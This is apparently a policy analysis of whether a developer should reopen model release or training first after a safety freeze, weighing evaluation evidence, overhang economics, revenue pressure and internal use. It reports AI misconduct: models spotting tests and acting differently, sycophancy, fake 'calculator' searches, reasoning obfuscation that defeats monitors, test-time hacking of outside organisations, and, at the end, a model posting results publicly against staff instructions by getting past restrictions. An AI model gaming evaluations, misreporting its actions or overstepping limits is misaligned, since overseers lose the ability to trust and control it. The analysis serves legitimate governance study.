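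Newer models seem better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, some from tests and the rest from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

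Conventional tests can be even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own records from several kinds of standard test. It labelled at least 98.9% of each kind as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 once guessed which benchmark it was taking.

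Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on this. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, while Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. The clearest experiment may be in *Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how far models' own values skew their answers. Telling the models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.

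Models may recognise a test without saying so, so counting how often they mention one doesn't establish how often they recognise it. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the extremely low rates of such mentions in its own tests as a lower bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

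All this favours releasing Alder if the aim is to learn how it really behaves, since customers' tasks mostly don't look like tests. Every RL task, by contrast, has some way of scoring the model, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored became slightly more common during training. If Birch behaved well during RL, Larkfield would have the same doubt about it that it now has about Alder.

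### Faults that appeared after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users so much that it endorsed delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI announced on 29 April that it had withdrawn the update, VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

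OpenAI explained afterwards that its laboratory tests had generally looked good, and that a trial had suggested the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval isn't surprising, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI also suspected that using customers' ratings in training had helped cause the problem, because people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. So a limited release can miss a fault if the developer measures only customer satisfaction.

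Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have since compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour made before release with the rates seen afterwards. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count the misbehaviour in those replies, and the same graders later count it in real conversations with the released model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model came out.

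The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they got the direction right 84% of the time. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

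Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found in hindsight that a simulation would have revealed it before that release. They also found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. With better engineering, developers could therefore learn from simulation some of what they now learn only from customers.

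Simulation can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't show up in a simulation of 1 million. Larkfield would have roughly a 10% chance of seeing it in the simulation, but customers would run into it about 30 times in 300 million conversations.

Simulation needs real conversations to start from, though they don't have to be recent. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. If Larkfield has an earlier product, it could use customers' conversations with that product to learn a fair amount about Alder before release. This works less well for long tasks with tools, where the simulator has to reproduce files,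 services and networks as well as text.

### Two economic models of learning from use

Economists have asked more generally whether to use a risky technology early to learn about its harms. Two models give different answers, mainly because they assume different ways of learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, the damage is proportional to how advanced the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

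Learning about the risk of a disaster proceeds at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). The formula has no term for use, so early use adds risk without speeding up learning. The best policy is to begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and spread slowly at first. In one numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years, or nearly 60 if the technology improves faster.

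On those numbers, we would also learn very little from a short wait. After one year without a disaster, the 20% falls only to about 19%, and after 20 years to about 8%. A freeze of a few weeks would leave it almost unchanged unless the developer used the time to investigate.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay depends on this assumption, which he calls "lab learning". In his own two-period model, people learn by using the technology. If it is harmful, the probability that they find out in the first period equals the extent of its use, rising from zero with no use to one with full use.

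Suppose that using the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 4, and that the chance of harm is 30%. (These numbers are invented and ignore the discount that Gans applies to the second period.) Full use in the first period is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, so people would stay away if they couldn't learn anything from it. But after that period they know whether the technology is harmful, and they continue only in the 70% of cases where it is harmless. The second period is therefore worth 0.7 on average, which brings the total to 0.5 and makes early use worthwhile despite the expected loss at first.

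If people can't stop, however, they expect to lose another 0.2 in the second period, for a total of −0.4, so full early use is a mistake. Gans finds that optimists should be more cautious when use is irreversible, because bad news would come too late to act on. People who are only mildly pessimistic may still gain from a partial trial, since good news could justify wider use later.

Which model fits Alder depends on the flaw. Flattery is close to what Gans assumes, because in OpenAI's case customers exposed it and the company could withdraw the update. A serious cyberattack is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster, because Larkfield could close the service but couldn't undo the attack. Together, the two models support releasing Alder early only if laboratory tests would miss its likely failures and Larkfield could reverse them.

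Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator first decides between immediate release and a controlled trial, then uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it.

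None of this settles when to resume training. Gans quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a pause in training, but treats it as a proposal to pause adoption. His argument could support releasing Alder, but Larkfield can't use it to decide what to do about Birch.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology keeps improving even while nobody uses it. That resembles a release freeze with training still open, but nobody in the model can stop the improvement, so the model can't show that training should continue. If anything, it supports reopening release first. When the potential damage is large, slower improvement eventually justifies wider use, because a disaster would involve a less powerful technology. A training limit might therefore make releasing Alder safer, although that stretches a model designed for a whole economy over several decades.

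### How far the evidence carries over to Birch

An advantage of releasing Alder first is that Larkfield would learn about it from millions of customers while training nothing bigger. But Larkfield also has to decide whether to train Birch, and much of what it learned from Alder might not apply.

Sometimes one model is a good guide to the next. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, then compared its forecasts with the assumption that the rates would be the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate on average, partly because the two models were so similar. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A previous model's record is useful where behavior stays about the same, but Larkfield wouldn't know beforehand where it would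 change. The study also looked at small steps within one series, and the researchers caution that their results may not hold if a new model can suddenly do much more.

The step from Sol to Astra was bigger, and Sol's record would have been misleading. It would have led OpenAI to expect Astra to attack the planted services in more than half of the tests, which was far too pessimistic. It would also have made OpenAI too optimistic about monitoring. OpenAI tests whether models can control their written reasoning, for example by alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of similar length, Sol followed such instructions 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Both changes make a model harder to monitor, so a monitor that worked well when customers used Alder might miss things that Birch did.

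Even models from the same generation can differ. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model that OpenAI launched after Astra, also left the planted services alone. OpenAI then gave both models a web-browsing task in which they could come across a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-6 Sol carried out the forbidden action in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, whereas Astra never did. The stronger model behaved better here, so Larkfield can't assume that Birch will be like Alder but worse.

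What Larkfield learns about people should last longer. Birch's customers would probably want many of the same things as Alder's, and criminals would try the tricks that had worked before. The WildChat forecasts support this, because messages people wrote to much older models still helped to predict how GPT-5.4 would behave. Alder's release would give Larkfield newer conversations, including ones in which the model used tools, but they would still leave out anything that people would attempt only with a stronger model.

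Larkfield can observe Birch only by training it, but it doesn't have to finish the run before comparing Birch with Alder. It could use Alder's record to forecast in advance how often Birch will misbehave on a fixed set of replayed customer conversations, then check the forecast on an early checkpoint from RL. If the forecast were badly wrong, Larkfield would know that Alder's record was a poor guide to Birch and could pause the run before Birch became any more capable.

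## What builds up behind each limit and the pressure it creates

Comparing Birch with Alder takes time. During that time, overhang builds up under a training limit, or finished models build up under a deployment freeze. Either could come out all at once when the limit ends, and the longer Larkfield waits, the more reason it has to want the limit lifted.

### Computing power behind a training limit

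A common objection to stopping large training runs is that developers would make up the lost time afterwards with one very big run. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that this would happen only if the limit ended suddenly or developers evaded it. Developers that resumed training would also have to be able to catch up to where they would have been without the limit.

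AI Impacts describes two simple models of catching up. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the developer jumps back to that curve as soon as it is allowed to train again. In the other, progress restarts from where it stopped and continues at the old rate, so a six-month halt delays all later progress by six months. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

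Suppose the computing power that Larkfield can use for its largest training run normally grows fivefold a year. After a halt of t years, its first run could be 5^(ct) times as big as the one it postponed, where c is the share of the missed growth that it recovers at once, measured on a logarithmic scale. The value of c ranges from 0 (no catch-up) to 1 (full catch-up).

| Length of halt | Full catch-up | Half | None |
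| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 days | 1.05 times | 1.02 times | No increase |
| Six weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | No increase |
| Six months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | No increase |
| Two years | 25 times | 5 times | No increase |

OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days, and Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. On these assumptions, neither was long enough for much to build up. A government that stopped training for two years would have a much larger buildup to deal with.

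The calculation assumes smooth growth, but a company's computing power jumps whenever a new data centre opens. After six weeks, Larkfield might have the same number of chips or twice as many. Anthropic may be close to such a jump. It agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power and expected to have all of it by December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Pretraining of its next model is due to start in January 2027. If Anthropic uses some of those chips for the run, it could have gained more than 20% by waiting.

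The fivefold figure also assumes that developers keep spending more. Better hardware alone would produce a much smaller overhang. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who expected the computing power a given sum buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, which would multiply it by 16 in ten years and by 256 in twenty. At that rate, it would grow by only about 15% during a six-month halt. Because of the overhang risk, PauseAI wants to pause hardware improvements too, though it also thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely.

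Whether the developer keeps spending on chips depends partly on which limit lifts first. In a long full halt, Larkfield might stop buying chips it had no use for. If it may sell Alder, it can use new chips to serve customers and pay for them with the revenue. When the training limit lifts, Larkfield can move those chips to Birch. So reopening release first probably builds up more computing power than a full halt of the same length.

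Larkfield would need more than computing power, however. AI Impacts points out that a very large run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and Larkfield can't buy that experience. Researchers also discover some better methods only at larger scale. They could keep improving methods in small experiments, but AI Impacts doubts that a limit on big runs would speed this up much, because staff who build large runs can't easily switch to inventing algorithms.

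Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two to three days. If that is right, the company recovers about 94% of the lost time. This is only a rough guide to c, because the estimate concerns when capabilities arrive, not the size of training runs.

How much a company can catch up after a halt also determines how much of its lead it loses. If Larkfield can catch up fully, it loses little of its technical lead, though rivals may win customers in the meantime. If it can't catch up at all, it loses the whole period's progress but creates no overhang. Someone who argues that a training limit would both destroy the leader's advantage and cause a huge jump afterwards is treating the same months of progress as both lost and recovered.

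### Finished models behind a deployment freeze

The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. If the best models gain about 15 points a year on it, a four-month deployment freeze holds back about 5 points, on top of whatever improvement Alder already offered when the freeze began. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for about four months.

The 5 points are based on the assumption that Larkfield keeps up with the industry's best models, that the freeze doesn't slow its training, and that it releases its newest model as soon as it is allowed to. If less revenue means smaller training runs, Larkfield will have less to release. If it sells only Alder at first and keeps Birch for further tests, customers will get the improvement in two parts.

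Capability held back by a deployment freeze can reach the public faster than capability held back by a training limit. Larkfield needs weeks or months to turn stored chips into a model, and it can stop partway. A finished model can reach millions of people on the day the freeze ends. A commenter on the AI Impacts post estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight. On those figures, the chips that trained it could run 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. So if Larkfield had already trained Birch when a court suddenly struck down both limits, the public would have less time to prepare for it.

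The public would also be less ready. AI Impacts argues that safety researchers can learn from a model without a general release if companies share it with them, but that society mostly needs widespread use to prepare for stronger systems. Demonstrations can partly substitute for that use. For example, Larkfield could show banks what Birch does to a copy of their software, but that wouldn't teach millions of people how to work with Birch.

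The commercial value of capability falls while it accumulates. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late October 2026. If the price fell steadily, it fell by about 15% a month. At that rate, a four-month freeze would nearly halve what Larkfield could charge for Alder.

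TechCentral.ie also reports Epoch's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months on average. After a freeze of that length, a criminal might be able to download an open model about as good as Alder. Withholding Alder would then cost Larkfield money and prevent little misuse. But the gap could be much larger for some skills than for others, so Larkfield would need to check whether the open model was as good as Alder at the dangerous ones.

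### Ending a limit suddenly or in steps

A training limit can end suddenly for many reasons. AI Impacts mentions a fixed expiry date, a condition being met, a court ruling, and a government changing its mind after a foreign breakthrough. It advises anyone who sets a ceiling on training to plan what will follow it, such as a ceiling that rises gradually or safety audits of each run.

Suppose a government has stopped large runs for six months and full catch-up is possible. If it lifts the limit overnight, Larkfield can immediately train a model with 2.2 times the computing power of the one it postponed. The government could instead allow the postponed run first and then raise the ceiling tenfold a year. The computing power Larkfield could use without a ceiling would still be growing fivefold a year, so the ceiling would reach that level after s years, where 10^s = 5^(0.5 + s). That gives s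 ≈ 1.16, or about 14 months. After a two-year halt, the ceiling would take more than four and a half years to reach it.

Training runs would still grow twice as fast as usual during those 14 months, but testers could examine models of each size before developers trained larger ones. If the ceiling rose only fivefold a year, the six-month delay would be permanent.

Small steps matter most when models are close to being dangerous. AI Impacts argues that time is especially valuable to safety researchers at that point, because they have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. A sudden jump could skip the models they would have learned the most from.

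A rising ceiling also creates a problem because companies know the schedule. Larkfield would buy chips for the next increase before anyone had tested the models from the last one, then complain if the government postponed that increase. The government could reduce this problem if, from the start, it made every increase depend on test results.

Larkfield can also end a deployment freeze in steps by releasing Alder some months before Birch. That is easy if Birch is still in training when Alder's safeguards are ready. If Birch is finished too, Larkfield has to spend money launching a model it knows is second best, so its managers will probably want to skip Alder. Customers would then get both improvements at once. A regulator that wanted smaller steps would have to approve Alder early enough for it to be worth selling.

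### Revenue and bills under each order

In the release-first order, Larkfield earns money from Alder while it waits, and those sales make investors more willing to fund Birch. Anthropic says each new version of Claude has increased its sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even a small part of such revenue would pay for a lot of chips for the next training run.

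Pressure to lift the training limit would therefore build slowly at first, then faster as Alder aged. If the limit applied to the whole industry, weaker developers could keep training up to it until their models were about as good as the leader's. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", and a shared limit would speed this up. The leader would have the strongest reason to lobby against the limit, while a company still catching up might be happy to keep it.

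The training-first order costs Larkfield money immediately, because the company pays for Birch while Alder earns nothing and rivals sell their newest models. Anthropic told investors that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. After six months without a release, it would have no models that new. Many customers would keep using older versions of Claude, so Anthropic wouldn't lose 80% of its revenue, but those customers would be comparing the older versions with newer models from other companies.

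Customers can switch models quickly. On Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers apparently moved a lot of cheap work to open models while continuing to pay Anthropic for work that needed a better model. A company with an ageing model would have trouble keeping the more demanding work.

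Anthropic's growth in the third quarter gives some idea of the cost of falling behind. Its revenue grew 45% that quarter, down from 145% in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its competitors'. He also mentions customers' objections to how one model handled their data, and claims that people use less AI in summer. Growth of 45% in a quarter is still very fast, so a few months with weaker products didn't do Anthropic serious financial damage.

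A longer freeze would be more dangerous because Anthropic's bills are mostly fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but much of its infrastructure costs the same regardless. If growth slows too much, Anthropic could run short of cash or default on its financing. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is about 13 years of revenue at its early-2026 rate, or about six at its third-quarter rate. The SpaceXAI contracts alone will cost roughly $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

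But Anthropic has plenty of cash. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share offering in November raised another $81 billion, according to WPXI. Together that is about half of the $417 billion. Customers would also keep paying for older models during a freeze. Anthropic could easily afford to hold back a model for several months, but a smaller developer that had borrowed to train its first strong model might have to release it or go bankrupt.

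The training-first order therefore puts the pressure on the release decision. Larkfield's managers would have to judge whether Alder's filters were good enough while every month of further work cost them sales. In the release-first order, Larkfield has a financial reason to be patient for longer, because the chips meant for Birch can earn some revenue in the meantime, but that revenue also lets it prepare a bigger Birch.

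### Competitive pressure in 2026

OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It wants shared safety standards so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind a careless one. The complaint is plausible, but OpenAI has a reason to stress what it lost by stopping alone, because it is arguing for rules that would bind its rivals. The 11 days without training may also have set OpenAI back less than cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would have cancelled that release even without a halt on training.

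Anthropic's prospectus warns that safety measures could slow the company down, but this is weak evidence of how much they have slowed it. Companies commonly list a huge range of risks before they go public, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The figures on revenue and contracts are better evidence.

Some warnings in the prospectus also support caution. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. If Larkfield released Alder too early and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the company could lose more customers than it would have by waiting.

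A rival can release new models quickly. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, a market where Anthropic earns a lot of its money. But it is unclear when Anthropic's freeze began, so some or all of these launches may have come before it, and Google had presumably planned them long before the freeze.

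### Anthropic's changed pledge

The clearest sign of competitive pressure is that Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if Larkfield stops, an equally capable but less careful rival may release the same dangerous model a few weeks later. But the condition weakens the promise most when competition is strongest. The leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, as Lotz reported, so Anthropic could rarely be sure of having a significant lead.

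In November, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining for six weeks, even though it had given up an obligation to stop. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building new models. A six-week delay is compatible with that reading if the company expected the delay to do it little harm. For a halt of a year or more, the February change is the better guide, and it suggests that Larkfield might rewrite any promise about Birch once a rival came close. A promise would be more reliable if only a regulator or a contract with other developers could change it.

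### Investors and staff

Anthropic's share price is the main evidence against strong investor pressure. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares opened about 7% higher, as Nolan reported, and closed up 15.9% at $106.45.

It is much harder to show that they rewarded it. Tech Trenches pointed out that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Since October, when the prospectus came out, investors had also known about a delay of more than a month. And over the weekend there had been rumours, unconfirmed by the company, that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough against encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of a valuable new model.

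Even if investors did like the announcement, they were reacting to a short delay by a company that still had recent models on sale. Their reaction is weak evidence of what they would do if Larkfield kept Alder off the market for a year, though it suggests that not every pause frightens investors away. They may think a theft or a serious accident would cost more than a six-week delay, or they may hope that Amodei's proposed rules will slow Anthropic's rivals as well.

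Staff can push a company toward speed or toward caution. AI Impacts notes that a company making fast progress finds it easier to recruit and keep researchers, so a halt could drive some of them to a competitor. Amodei, by contrast, says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic over the speed of its work, so refusing to slow down can also drive some employees away.

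### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2019, Boeing kept building an airliner it couldn't deliver. Two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019. Boeing stopped deliveries, and in mid-April it cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42.

By December Boeing was storing about 400 finished aircraft on airfields and in car parks. Airlines pay most of the price of an aircraft on delivery, so Boeing was paying workers and suppliers to build planes that earned it almost nothing. It also kept predicting that the grounding would soon end. That month the FAA told Congress that its head, Steve Dickson, was concerned that Boeing was pursuing an unrealistic schedule and that some of Boeing's public statements seemed designed to make the agency act faster.

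On 16 December 2019 Boeing announced that it would suspend production in January 2020. It restarted the line at a low rate on 27 May, 175 days before the FAA approved the aircraft for flight on 18 November. Boeing therefore reopened production before delivery, just as the training-first order would reopen training before release. When the approval came, Boeing had about 450 undelivered aircraft, which took several years to deliver.

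The pressure on the FAA is the most useful part of the comparison for Larkfield. Every new aircraft made the grounding more expensive for Boeing, which tried to pass some of that pressure on to the FAA. A regulator examining Alder should expect the same if Larkfield keeps training, perhaps along with the argument that the country is wasting its best models. The FAA still kept the grounding in place for 20 months. It required new flight-control software, wiring changes and extra pilot training, and it chose to certify each stored aircraft itself instead of leaving that to Boeing.

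The FAA's power is also the first reason the comparison is limited. Boeing couldn't deliver the aircraft without the agency's approval, while OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to restart. If Boeing had been able to make that decision itself, the grounding would probably have ended much sooner.

The dangers of continuing were different too. Boeing was building more copies of one design with a known fault, and it could apply the same repair to all of them. Each extra parked aircraft was no more dangerous than the others. Birch would be a new and stronger system with faults that nobody had yet found, and people could copy it over the internet or use it to design its successor. Training is therefore much harder to justify during a freeze than aircraft production was.

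An aircraft also holds its value better than a model. Boeing could sell a plane built in 2019 to an airline in 2021, because a two-year-old airliner is nearly new. Its customers couldn't easily switch to Airbus, its main competitor, which had years of orders waiting. Larkfield's customers could switch to a rival in an afternoon, and after two years Alder would be worth very little. So a release freeze would hurt Larkfield sooner than the grounding hurt Boeing, relative to the size of each business.

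Boeing eventually stopped making more airliners partly because storing four hundred of them took a great deal of space, maintenance and cash. Withheld models fit on a few racks of disks, so storage would not stop Larkfield from training one after another. A regulator that reopened training first could impose a limit by refusing to let Larkfield begin another large run while it had more than one unreleased model. Larkfield could then train Birch while Alder remained unreleased, but it would have to release or permanently retire one of them before training anything stronger.

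## Where internal use belongs in the sequence

A regulator that told Larkfield to retire Alder would have to say whether "retire" means deleting the weights or only promising never to sell the model, in which case staff could keep using it. Anthropic was using a model this way in August 2026, when it disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and said it had no plans to release it. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, for tasks that a model carries out with tools, and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

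Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to release. A deployment freeze would not have affected it, because only people who worked for Anthropic were using it. Similarly, freezing Alder's release would keep it away from customers, but somebody would still have to decide what Larkfield's own staff and agents may do with it.

### Four uses of a withheld model

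Safety testing has the strongest case for continuing during a full halt, because without it Larkfield can't find out whether Alder is fit to release. The tests carry some risk, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but testers can use simulated targets and isolate the model from everything else.

In ordinary staff work, Alder drafts documents or writes code for Larkfield's billing system. This shows how Alder behaves on real tasks, which tests often fail to do. It also connects the model to the company's files and accounts, so a mistake can do more damage.

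Larkfield could also use Alder to find and fix security flaws in its own systems. This would make a later restart safer, since Birch would have fewer flaws to exploit. But Alder would be inspecting the same barriers that are supposed to contain it, so people or another model should check what it reports and what it changes.

The remaining use is research on stronger models. Alder might design experiments for Birch, write the code that will train it, or produce some of its training data. Of the four uses, this one weakens a training limit the most.

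These uses overlap in practice. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during testing before release. That work both tested the models and was useful to the company. If a halt permits "testing" without defining it, Larkfield could get a lot of work out of Alder and call it testing.

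### How research with Alder weakens a training limit

A training limit usually restricts the size of training runs, but better methods get more capability out of a run of the same size. Suppose Larkfield's researchers, working without Alder, halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability every year (an invented rate). After a one-year halt, Birch would be as capable as a model trained with twice the computing power before the halt. If Alder doubled the speed of the research, Birch would match a model trained with four times the computing power. Larkfield would have obeyed the limit all year, but the first model it trained afterwards would be a much bigger step than the one it postponed.

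Training runs small enough to stay within the limit would also improve, so Larkfield might not have to wait for the halt to end.

AI Impacts doubted that staff freed from large training runs could easily switch to improving methods. That doubt is reasonable for people, but Larkfield could use the chips it had reserved for Birch to run thousands of copies of Alder, and have them write and run small experiments. How much this helps depends on how good Alder is at research.

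Anthropic's figures suggest its models already do a lot of this work. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much the models speed up research. Much of the merged code may be routine, and a model can lead a piece of work while people supervise it. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to make its models look useful, although Anthropic also cites these trends when it asks for regulation.

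METR's estimate is better evidence because outsiders made it. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, according to Tech Trenches. On the central figures, the models would be improving at about 1.2 times their old pace without this help.

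The estimate is still rough. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also attributed most of the gain to AI assisting researchers, so a ban on Alder alone would have less effect if Larkfield's researchers could go back to an older model that helped nearly as much.

### Whether the risk stays inside

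In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued against treating unreleased models as safe. A thief could steal an unreleased model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act against its developer's intentions while staff were using it. The paper compares the usual practice of testing before release to crash-testing a car, which makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. METR thought research on dangerous pathogens was a closer comparison, because governments require strong security from laboratories doing that research long before they have anything to release.

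In 2026, models that developers were testing or using internally reached other people's systems several times.

| Developer | What happened | Who was affected | Was an unreleased model involved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, May | Gemini hacked into companies during a cybersecurity test | Three companies | Not stated |
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A model published its results against instructions | A public contest to train small language models | Yes |
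| OpenAI, July | Models broke into data-processing systems during a hacking test | Hugging Face | Yes, along with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | Claude models hacked into organisations during tests | Three organisations that Anthropic did not name | Yes, along with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 |
| Meta, disclosed 5 August | Muse hacked into a company during a security test | One company | Not stated |

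Most of the information about dates and victims comes from KTVU. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) identifies the mix of models in the Hugging Face attack. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the three models Anthropic named included an internal one.

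At least three of the five incidents therefore involved an unreleased model. That doesn't mean unreleased models are more dangerous per task, because developers probably test them more than released ones. Released models also took part in some of the attacks. The UK's AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Mythos 5 was behind most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol behind two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. A model's task and the systems it can reach seem to matter more than whether it has been released.

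The developers were also slow to notice. Hugging Face detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old test runs. Outsiders can't always trace an attack to its source. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the evaluator Transluce noted that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If Alder attacked somebody during a deployment freeze, Larkfield might not notice, and the victim might be unable to tell whom to contact.

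Outsiders can also get access to a restricted model. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April, when only selected partners were supposed to be able to use it.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A deployment freeze stops criminals from signing up as customers, but it does much less to prevent accidents caused by the model itself. Those depend on what Larkfield lets Alder do during the freeze.

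### Internal use as a monitored trial

One view is that internal use should come before release, as a closely monitored trial with a few users. The best example is the model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff and later restored. OpenAI had designed it to work on a problem for a very long time, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

The model's persistence caused trouble that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one case, staff asked it to improve an entry in a public contest and to post the results only in the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead, getting past restrictions that should have blocked it.

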